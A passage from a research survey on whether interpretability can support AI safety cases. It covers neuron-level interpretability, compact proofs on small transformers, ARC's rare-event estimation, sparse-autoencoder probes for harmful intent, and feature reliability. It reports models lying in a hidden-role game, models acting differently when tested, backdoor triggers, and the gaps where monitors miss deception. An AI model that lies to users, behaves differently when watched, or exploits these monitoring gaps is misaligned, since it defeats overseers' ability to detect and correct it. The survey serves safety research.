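This is good evidence that InceptionV1's last layer was messy for reasons that can be fixed. It is weaker evidence about language models, where the 90% figure depends on someone's judgement of which jobs are related. In one case, the audit tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, because it checked only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". The correction seems fair, but someone who keeps looking for a connection will often find one. It is also hard to name a broad concept that covers citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean.

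A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is harder to dismiss. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge could distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also ablated neurons and substituted the activations the judge predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

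Random text is an easy comparison, however. A description like "text about Colorado" would pass such a test, but a detector of deceit has to distinguish a model that is lying from one that is writing a story about a liar. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A single network may even compute both with and without superposition. In *Computation in superposition*, a small network learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly through superposition and partly with neurons that didn't use it.

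### Anthropic's evidence

Most earlier studies examined what makes a neuron active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output, which means interpreting $w_i$. They used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

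A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so inspectors could interpret it the same way throughout most of the model. Facts were spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

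In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, one neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks like a mixture of religion and hacking if judged by what activates it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The 2023 results and the 1% figure can therefore both be correct, because they measure different things.

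Safety monitoring requires knowing why a neuron is active, which can't be determined from its output alone, even if that output is consistent. Activity in the "John" neuron doesn't show whether the user is asking about the Bible or about cracking passwords. Similarly, a neuron that adds "secure" might be active both when the model's code is secure and when the model is lying about it. The J-lens is also imperfect. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the text positions the lens averages over add a lot of noise, and released an improved version. Because the lens is designed to find concepts that can be put into words, it may also be inaccurate for neurons that do internal bookkeeping.

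Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their results on *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, are more useful for a safety case. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A developer who relied on the model's low test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

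### The unexplained remainder

A remainder of 2–4% is small for research but large for a safety case. If the same share applied to Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736 poles, between 18,000 and 35,000 of them would be unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. The remainder would have room for more than a hundred mechanisms of that size. Nobody has shown that the remainder contains anything dangerous, but the developer would have to argue that it doesn't.

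Weak activations are also hard to account for, because the descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

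As with dictionaries, a small average rise can hide rare failures. Weak activations can also add up. Suppose the 3,776 neurons each contribute a vector of length 0.01. The sum has a length of about 0.6 if the vectors point in random directions, but almost 38 if they all point the same way. Anthropic had a related problem with an earlier type of model that it designed to have readable neurons. It came to suspect that a step it had added to restore performance let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations", according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

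The 2.9% result may also make the neurons look better than they are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the test left out the model's *shared expert*, an MLP that processes every word fragment. When it is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better ranking would need only 12%.

The same post measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per word fragment. Inspectors would therefore have more to read in the models that most need a safety case. The measurements don't test whether each neuron has one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to test that next.

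### One main job and a rare second one

A neuron can have one main mode and another that appears only occasionally. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode in their appendix. Their methods found that one, but rarer modes would be harder to find. Suppose one in 1,000 of a pole's strong activations belongs to a second mode. An inspector who reads 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of seeing only the main mode. To have a 95% chance of seeing the second mode at least once, the inspector would need to read about 3,000. Reading that many for every pole in Qwen3-8B would mean reading about 2.7 billion passages.

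Recursive generalization implies that a neuron's second function should resemble its first. This is some comfort, but a related function can still be dangerous. For example, a neuron used for reassuring customers might also come to be used for reassuring them falsely, and an auditor could reasonably count both uses as one function.

Reading more passages won't help if none of them contains the trigger. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and wanted to see results on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Neither this post nor the one by inneratom-ai had any replies in its comments by early December.

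Inspectors can partly get around this by starting from the neuron. Goodfire's agents used their descriptions of neurons to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion word fragments. But searching for the strongest activation will probably produce another example of the neuron's main function. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that relies mainly on the weights. The method found a neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English, and it can find neurons that were never active on the sample text. However, it works on the first layer of a very small model, where a neuron's inputs are simplest.

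### Attention and the running sum

The list of neurons covers only part of the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the *residual stream*, a running sum that the model keeps at each position in the text. It starts with a vector for the word fragment at that position, and each layer adds to it:

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \left(\text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}\right)$$

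Neurons account exactly for the updates that MLP blocks make, given the blocks' inputs. They don't explain attention, which attribution graphs also left unexplained. This gap limits how well inspectors can understand the neurons themselves. For example, the neuron for American and Commonwealth English depends on attention to summarise the surrounding text, so inspectors can't explain when it is active without also explaining attention.

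Clean neurons also wouldn't rid the residual stream of superposition. The stream usually has several thousand dimensions, and 442,368 neurons write to it in Qwen3-8B, so their output vectors have to overlap. Many neurons with accurate, harmless labels could each contribute a little to a direction for deceit. Inspectors would have to check the neurons' summed outputs as well as the individual neurons, which brings back the problem of harmful combinations.

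Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need separate tools for the residual stream and attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's team had historically focused mainly on fully decomposing models. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

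## Proofs about small transformers that are fully understood

Researchers have come close to fully decomposing transformers small enough to study weight by weight, though nobody has fully decomposed a commercial language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to prove mathematically that a model's accuracy is above a certain level. Such a proof holds even if the inspectors have missed or misunderstood part of the model. Their mistakes only lower the accuracy they can guarantee, sometimes to almost zero, whereas a gap in a feature dictionary may go unnoticed.

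### Finding the largest of four numbers

The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and these versions were right on an average of 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its computation splits into three parts:

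- *Attention scores* determine how much the model attends to each number. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.
- *Copying* makes the model more likely to output the numbers it attends to.
- *The direct path* runs from the last number straight to the output and has little effect.

Given 12, 50, 31 and 7, the model's attention to 50 is billions of times its attention to 31. If the 31 were a 49, it would get almost a quarter of the attention, so inputs with close numbers are harder. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

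The statement to prove is

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs the model gets right}}{64^4} \ge b.$$

Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights and an argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the team measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

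The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This requires no understanding of the model and gives its exact accuracy, but it takes about 141 trillion operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply that count by about 80.

The *cubic* proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. This means the model must be right on (12, 50, 31, 7) if it is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, such as (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7). The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

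The *sub-cubic* proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about the group. They also assume the worst about different parts of the model separately, which can be too pessimistic because the worst cases for two parts may require different inputs. Separating each part's average effect from its variation removes some of this pessimism. Without that step, the guarantee in the basic version falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

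The most compact proofs replace the full table of attention scores with one rule, that larger numbers score higher, and a limit on how far the real scores can depart from it. The *low-rank* versions still multiply some of the weight tables together to find that limit, but the *quadratic* versions don't.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
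| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column is the team's measure of understanding. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to know everything the model does, assuming the proof describes the model's structure correctly. For brute force, that means 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values.

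Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the understanding was more accurate, meaning that the model's attention scores followed the single rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of a model, regardless of how those explanations were produced.

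The evidence linking understanding to proof length is weaker at the compact end of the table, where the last five proofs take about the same amount of computation. In the quadratic proofs, the computation needed to handle attention grows more slowly with model size. But the team never found an efficient way to handle copying, and the computation this takes grows as fast as before.

These proofs cover every possible input, which no test or feature dictionary for a language model can do, but they guarantee only average performance. The cubic proof leaves almost 790,000 inputs uncertified, and if someone had trained the model to fail on one input, that input could be among them.

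### How small errors add up

Each simplification leaves a remainder that the inspectors can't explain. Because a proof has to hold in every case, they must assume that the remainder does as much damage as possible. This assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly for one remainder, but it weakens it severely when several combine.

The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying four tables of weights. As a toy example, suppose each table has an unexplained remainder whose entries are either 0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern to the signs, and that each multiplication adds up 32 products. After two remainders are multiplied, each entry is a sum of 32 terms of 0.01 or −0.01. Most of the terms cancel, so a typical sum is $0.01 \times \sqrt{32}$, or about 0.057. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries can't rule out that all the terms have the same sign, so its bound is $0.01 \times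 32 = 0.32$.

| Multiplications | Typical real error | Error the proof must allow for | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 3.3 | 181 |

With each multiplication, the real error shrinks while the error the proof must allow for grows. If the right answer is ahead by 1 point, the real error never changes the answer, but after two multiplications the proof can no longer guarantee it. In a model where each multiplication adds up 4,096 products, the allowance after three multiplications would be about 262,000 times the real error.

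Inspectors could find the actual error by multiplying out the tables, but the short proofs are meant to avoid that work. In a deeper network, the nonlinear steps between the tables would prevent inspectors from multiplying everything out.

Gross and colleagues measured the same effect in one of their models. The actual remainder changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, which is small because raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. Multiplying together the most that each of the four tables could stretch its input gave an upper bound of 43. With that bound, a proof can't establish which of two numbers gets more attention unless they are more than six apart. A measure of each table's size that takes less computation gave a bound of 2,732, which is too large to be useful for any pair of numbers. A more refined method lowered the bound to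 5.67, but took more computation than the least demanding methods.

The team suspects that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel in a neural network. If so, a large model could be safe even if no proof of its safety is short enough to find.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea by trying to find *heuristic explanations*, which describe a model's structure well enough to estimate its behaviour without strict proof. The estimate treats two quantities as independent unless the explanation gives a reason to think they are related. In the toy example, this assumption would give a typical error of 0.018 after three multiplications, instead of an allowance of 3.3.

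Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can be wrong because it treats structured parts of a model as random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the four remainders in their model with random tables of similar values, the largest difference between scores was about 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real model. An estimate that treated the remainders as random would have been almost 30% too low, because they had some structure that the explanation left out. The omission hardly mattered here, but in a model that needs a safety case, the missing structure might be dangerous.

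ARC's main reason for wanting such estimates is that tests can't measure very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model, and $C$ is a formal rule that returns 1 if an output is bad and 0 if it isn't. A tester who runs 10,000 inputs will almost certainly see no bad outputs whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

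Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the explanation shows that they are independent. Multiplying the three chances gives $10^{-18}$. Testers could measure the chances separately with about three million samples, but would need about $10^{18}$ to see all three conditions hold at once.

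The estimate relies heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three true. Each condition still has a probability of about one in a million, so the measurements look the same, but the true probability of a catastrophe is about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. A concealed backdoor could work this way. ARC argues that such a connection must have some cause in the model's structure, and that a good enough explanation would include it. The estimate therefore also requires a kind of completeness, because the explanation has to cover every connection that makes the dangerous event much more likely.

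ARC also does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. This avoids the problem of labelling features correctly, but it also means that people could not check an explanation by reading it, as they can with the account of how the small model finds the largest number.

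### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Its working conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC hopes such methods will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

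In 2025, ARC reported a mechanistic method that matched sampling on a geometry problem with randomly chosen boundaries, and extended it to some other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The main result of 2026 concerns untrained networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated such a network's average output without running it on any input. They started with the known distribution of inputs and worked out, layer by layer, each neuron's average activation, how the activations vary together, and some finer details of their distribution.

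The probability of a rare event can be easier to calculate from a formula than to estimate by sampling. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a standard formula gives the chance of a value above 6 as about one in a billion. Estimating that chance by sampling would take billions of samples. But the formula assumes the distribution is exactly normal, and a small departure far from the mean could make the estimate wrong by a large factor.

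In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would again beat sampling in wider networks.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events in four-layer networks of the same width. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero for such events. Their method beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

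The networks in these experiments had about 330,000 weights, around 40 times as many as the model in the proofs, but they were untrained. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method has good guarantees only for random weights. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that designing good methods for trained networks is difficult "even for tiny models".

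Researchers have estimated the probability of rare events in real language models, but only for simple events. The 2024 paper estimated how likely a model is to produce one particular word fragment next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same kind of event at probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. The steps depend on the model's score for that fragment, which measures how close the model came to producing it. Nobody has a comparable score for how close a model came to deceiving someone.

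### Why ARC thinks the bet is worth making

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has returned to lead it, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he warned that AI systems already adjust their behaviour when they notice a test, a problem that an estimate made from the weights would avoid.

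According to Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), Christiano also called for "independent verification that those risks are being adequately managed". A compact proof would suit this well, because an outsider with the weights could rerun the program and get the same bound. ARC's estimates would be harder to verify. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide a computation in the same way. To get around this, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording each structure in the model as it forms during training. An outsider would then need a trustworthy record of training as well as the finished model.

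Even a method with a good record might not explain the right things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that a method for finding the causes of a model's good performance has no reason to explain scheming that doesn't affect performance. The method would have to include the scheming while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

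*Returning to ARC* (2026) separates ARC's plan into two bets. Christiano thinks the first, that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation takes about as much effort as training the model did. No one can yet predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems, though anyone can measure this by running it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

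### Stating what the model must not do

Both methods need a mathematical definition of the behaviour in question. This is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, because there are finitely many inputs, each has one right answer, and the output shows whether the model gave it. The theorem that Gross and colleagues use would work for any other aspect of performance that someone can specify formally.

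Deception is much harder to specify. If a model tells a user that a piece of code is secure when it isn't, the model may be lying or mistaken. The output is the same either way, so no rule based only on outputs can distinguish the two. A definition would have to refer to what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The inspectors would then need a reliable way to read both from the model's activations before they could state the theorem.

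ARC's 2025 post considers a practical substitute, in which a group of AI models investigates each output and decides whether it is catastrophic. Their verdict plays the role of $C$, so the claim becomes precise enough to estimate. But the probability of a real catastrophe has two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{catastrophe}] = \Pr[\text{catastrophe and } C = 1] + \Pr[\text{catastrophe and } C = 0].$$

An estimate that $C$ almost never returns 1 limits only the part where the investigators notice the catastrophe. A model cleverer than the investigators could fool them, and those cases fall in the other part. ARC has a separate plan for this problem.

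A proof also needs a defined distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues weighted every set of four numbers equally, but nobody can write down the distribution of what people will ask a commercial model. ARC thinks it is safe to learn this distribution from samples, because nothing has shaped users' questions to fool the model's overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure, and the samples may not include a rare trigger.

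*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. ARC has considered checking whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, which would avoid the need to fully define that target. The check would flag an answer that earned approval through a different mechanism from the usual one, and it might catch deception without a definition of deception. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

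## Google DeepMind's test of features as detectors of harmful intent

Researchers can build a detector without mathematically defining what it detects. They can train a probe on labelled examples, or pick a feature with a suitable label, and then count the detector's mistakes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared how well features and ordinary probes recognise harmful requests. The probes did better, including on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected features to have the advantage.

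### Harmful requests in disguise

Nobody can check a dictionary against a list of a model's true features, so the team looked for a practical task that a good dictionary should do well on. They chose detecting *harmful intent*, meaning that the user is asking for something harmful, whether or not the model agrees to help.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, texts meant to trick a model into complying, for example by asking it to play a character. It also made some alarming requests harmless by putting them inside an innocent task, such as counting their words. A detector that reacted only to alarming words would fail on these.

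The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. It scored each detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

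The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these scored 0.0018 lower than a probe trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the score fell by 0.048, from 0.999 to 0.951, which means ranking about 5% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.1%. The dictionary had therefore discarded information about harm that hardly mattered on familiar prompts, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss.

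### Why the features did worse

The team had expected features to help because a probe with access to every dimension can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A handful of features with clear meanings, such as danger or violence, seemed less likely to do so. Smith and colleagues offered four possible reasons why this didn't work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
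- The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- Some of the relevant concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- Accidental patterns may have features that are just as clear as those for the relevant concepts, so a probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

The researchers suspected a mixture of two problems. The dictionaries may have learned some concepts badly or missed them, which better dictionaries could fix. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might have no short list of entries that an inspector could monitor to detect it.

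Features did help the team find accidental patterns in the data. One of the best features for separating the two original collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This probably improved the ordinary probes' results too, although other methods could perhaps have found the same problems without features.

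The test covered one concept, the user's harmful intent, in one model. The monitor in Grosse's 2024 sketch has to detect the model's own intent, for which nobody has thousands of realistic labelled examples. Smith and colleagues noted that Apollo Research had also found that ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than features did, while an Anthropic team had found a slight advantage for features in detecting biology-related misuse. These and other results led DeepMind's team to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

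### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods using one set of examples and scored it on another, then repeated the process with feature-based probes added to the options. This imitates the choice a developer would face. Reporting the best final score from many dictionaries would have favoured features by luck.

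With plenty of training data, the process chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average score. The team then made the tasks harder by giving the probes as few as two training examples, making one of the two answers rare, or mislabeling up to half the training examples. Features still did not improve the average score. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language, feature-based probes often did worse than a standard linear probe.

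The labels on features sometimes helped to explain a failure. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another had a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments. After reading the labels, the researchers repaired the probe by keeping only the most relevant feature, which raised its score on unfamiliar text by 0.024. Such a repair is harder with an ordinary probe. However, another of the three tasks they examined seemed to need all eight features.

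In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team said it was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until it found stronger methods to compare them with. A safety case that reports only how well a feature performs can mislead in the same way, because a simpler detector might do as well or better.

### Retraining the dictionary

Retraining a dictionary is a simple way to check whether its features depend on the model or on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting point. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another so that the average similarity was as high as possible.

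They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They compared the directions that read the features and, separately, the directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both comparisons, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees) in each.

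Even so, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight, so the nine together contained more than 100,000 different features by this measure.

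Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. If a developer retrains a dictionary, a useful feature on a watch list could likewise have no close match in the new one.

Larger dictionaries also agreed less with one another, while longer training increased agreement. Developers who enlarge a dictionary to make it more complete may therefore make it less reproducible. Dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty, shown in the formula near the start of this report, agreed more than those with a popular newer design.

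Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a more reassuring pattern. They trained 96 dictionaries on the small model GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Most features reappeared in nearly all the dictionaries or almost none. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less.

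Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but the region of activation space that they covered together did. The dictionaries may have been different descriptions of the same real structure, much as two surveyors can describe one field using grids at different angles. This is good evidence that the unstable features aren't just noise. But the region as a whole has no label, and an inspector needs individual features to label and watch.

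The team also built dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction. This could make a monitor more reproducible, but it might also remove rare features, which have little effect on average reconstruction but may be very important to a safety case.

### Comparing features with random directions

Researchers commonly judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how well its features work as labels, detectors and controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that a dictionary has found the right features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others.

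Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 entries, enough for the whole list. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones. A score in this range is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found most of a model's features. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. But real features probably aren't arranged like the artificial ones, so the 7–9% doesn't carry over to Claude.

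The same paper contains the experiment with nearly random directions that Shi and colleagues reported, which used real activations from Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of one feature as a detector | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

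The last test might, for example, replace some of the feature readings for Paris with those for Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The restricted dictionaries were only partly random, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees while keeping the required cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to the starting direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions did improve those results.

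But in one of the single-feature detection tests, completely random directions matched fully trained ones, and both scored 0.70. In a dictionary of more than 73,000 features, some will fit almost any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A developer could make the same comparison in a safety case to show that the monitored features do clearly better than the best ones from a random dictionary.

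### How accurate the labels are

Language models usually write the labels for features and also score them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help people check the labels. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features.

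By these estimates, 45–51% of the features had good explanations. Another 43–46% were active on examples so varied that the researchers could see no coherent pattern. Better labels wouldn't help with those features, because the problem was in the dictionary itself.

The team also tried accepting or rejecting labels by their automatic scores alone, using the tool's default thresholds. On a reference set of 233 features, this method classified 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as having good explanations. It correctly identified only 10% of the features with no coherent pattern, while individual researchers identified 67–87%. It was better at recognising features with good explanations.

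The exact percentages are uncertain because the reference labels came from one of the paper's authors, who consulted a language model's judgements, and the classifier's labels often disagreed with them. But all three researchers found that the most common failure was the lack of a coherent pattern. A developer who relied on automatic scores would have mostly overlooked this failure.

Some labels looked accurate until the researchers compared two features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. As with absorption, an inspector who watched only the general feature would miss cases that its label seemed to cover.

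### Deception features that stayed inactive

A label can also describe a topic when the inspector needs to detect an action. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game of hidden roles. The model secretly leads one team, the other players ask which side it is on, and lying gives it the best chance of winning. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

They used a public dictionary for one of Google's Gemma models to see which features were active during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples, though one about secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team raised and lowered more than 100 features related to deception, and the model still lied. Turning down a feature for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning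 them.

Goldowsky-Dill had suggested that inspectors look for deception features in games where players have to lie. These results support searching in such games, but not choosing features by their labels. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to text about deceit and stay inactive when the model deceives someone.

The evidence is preliminary. The team ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and lost some of its records. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the model may have represented its answer as good play, which would have little connection to dishonesty in ordinary conversation.

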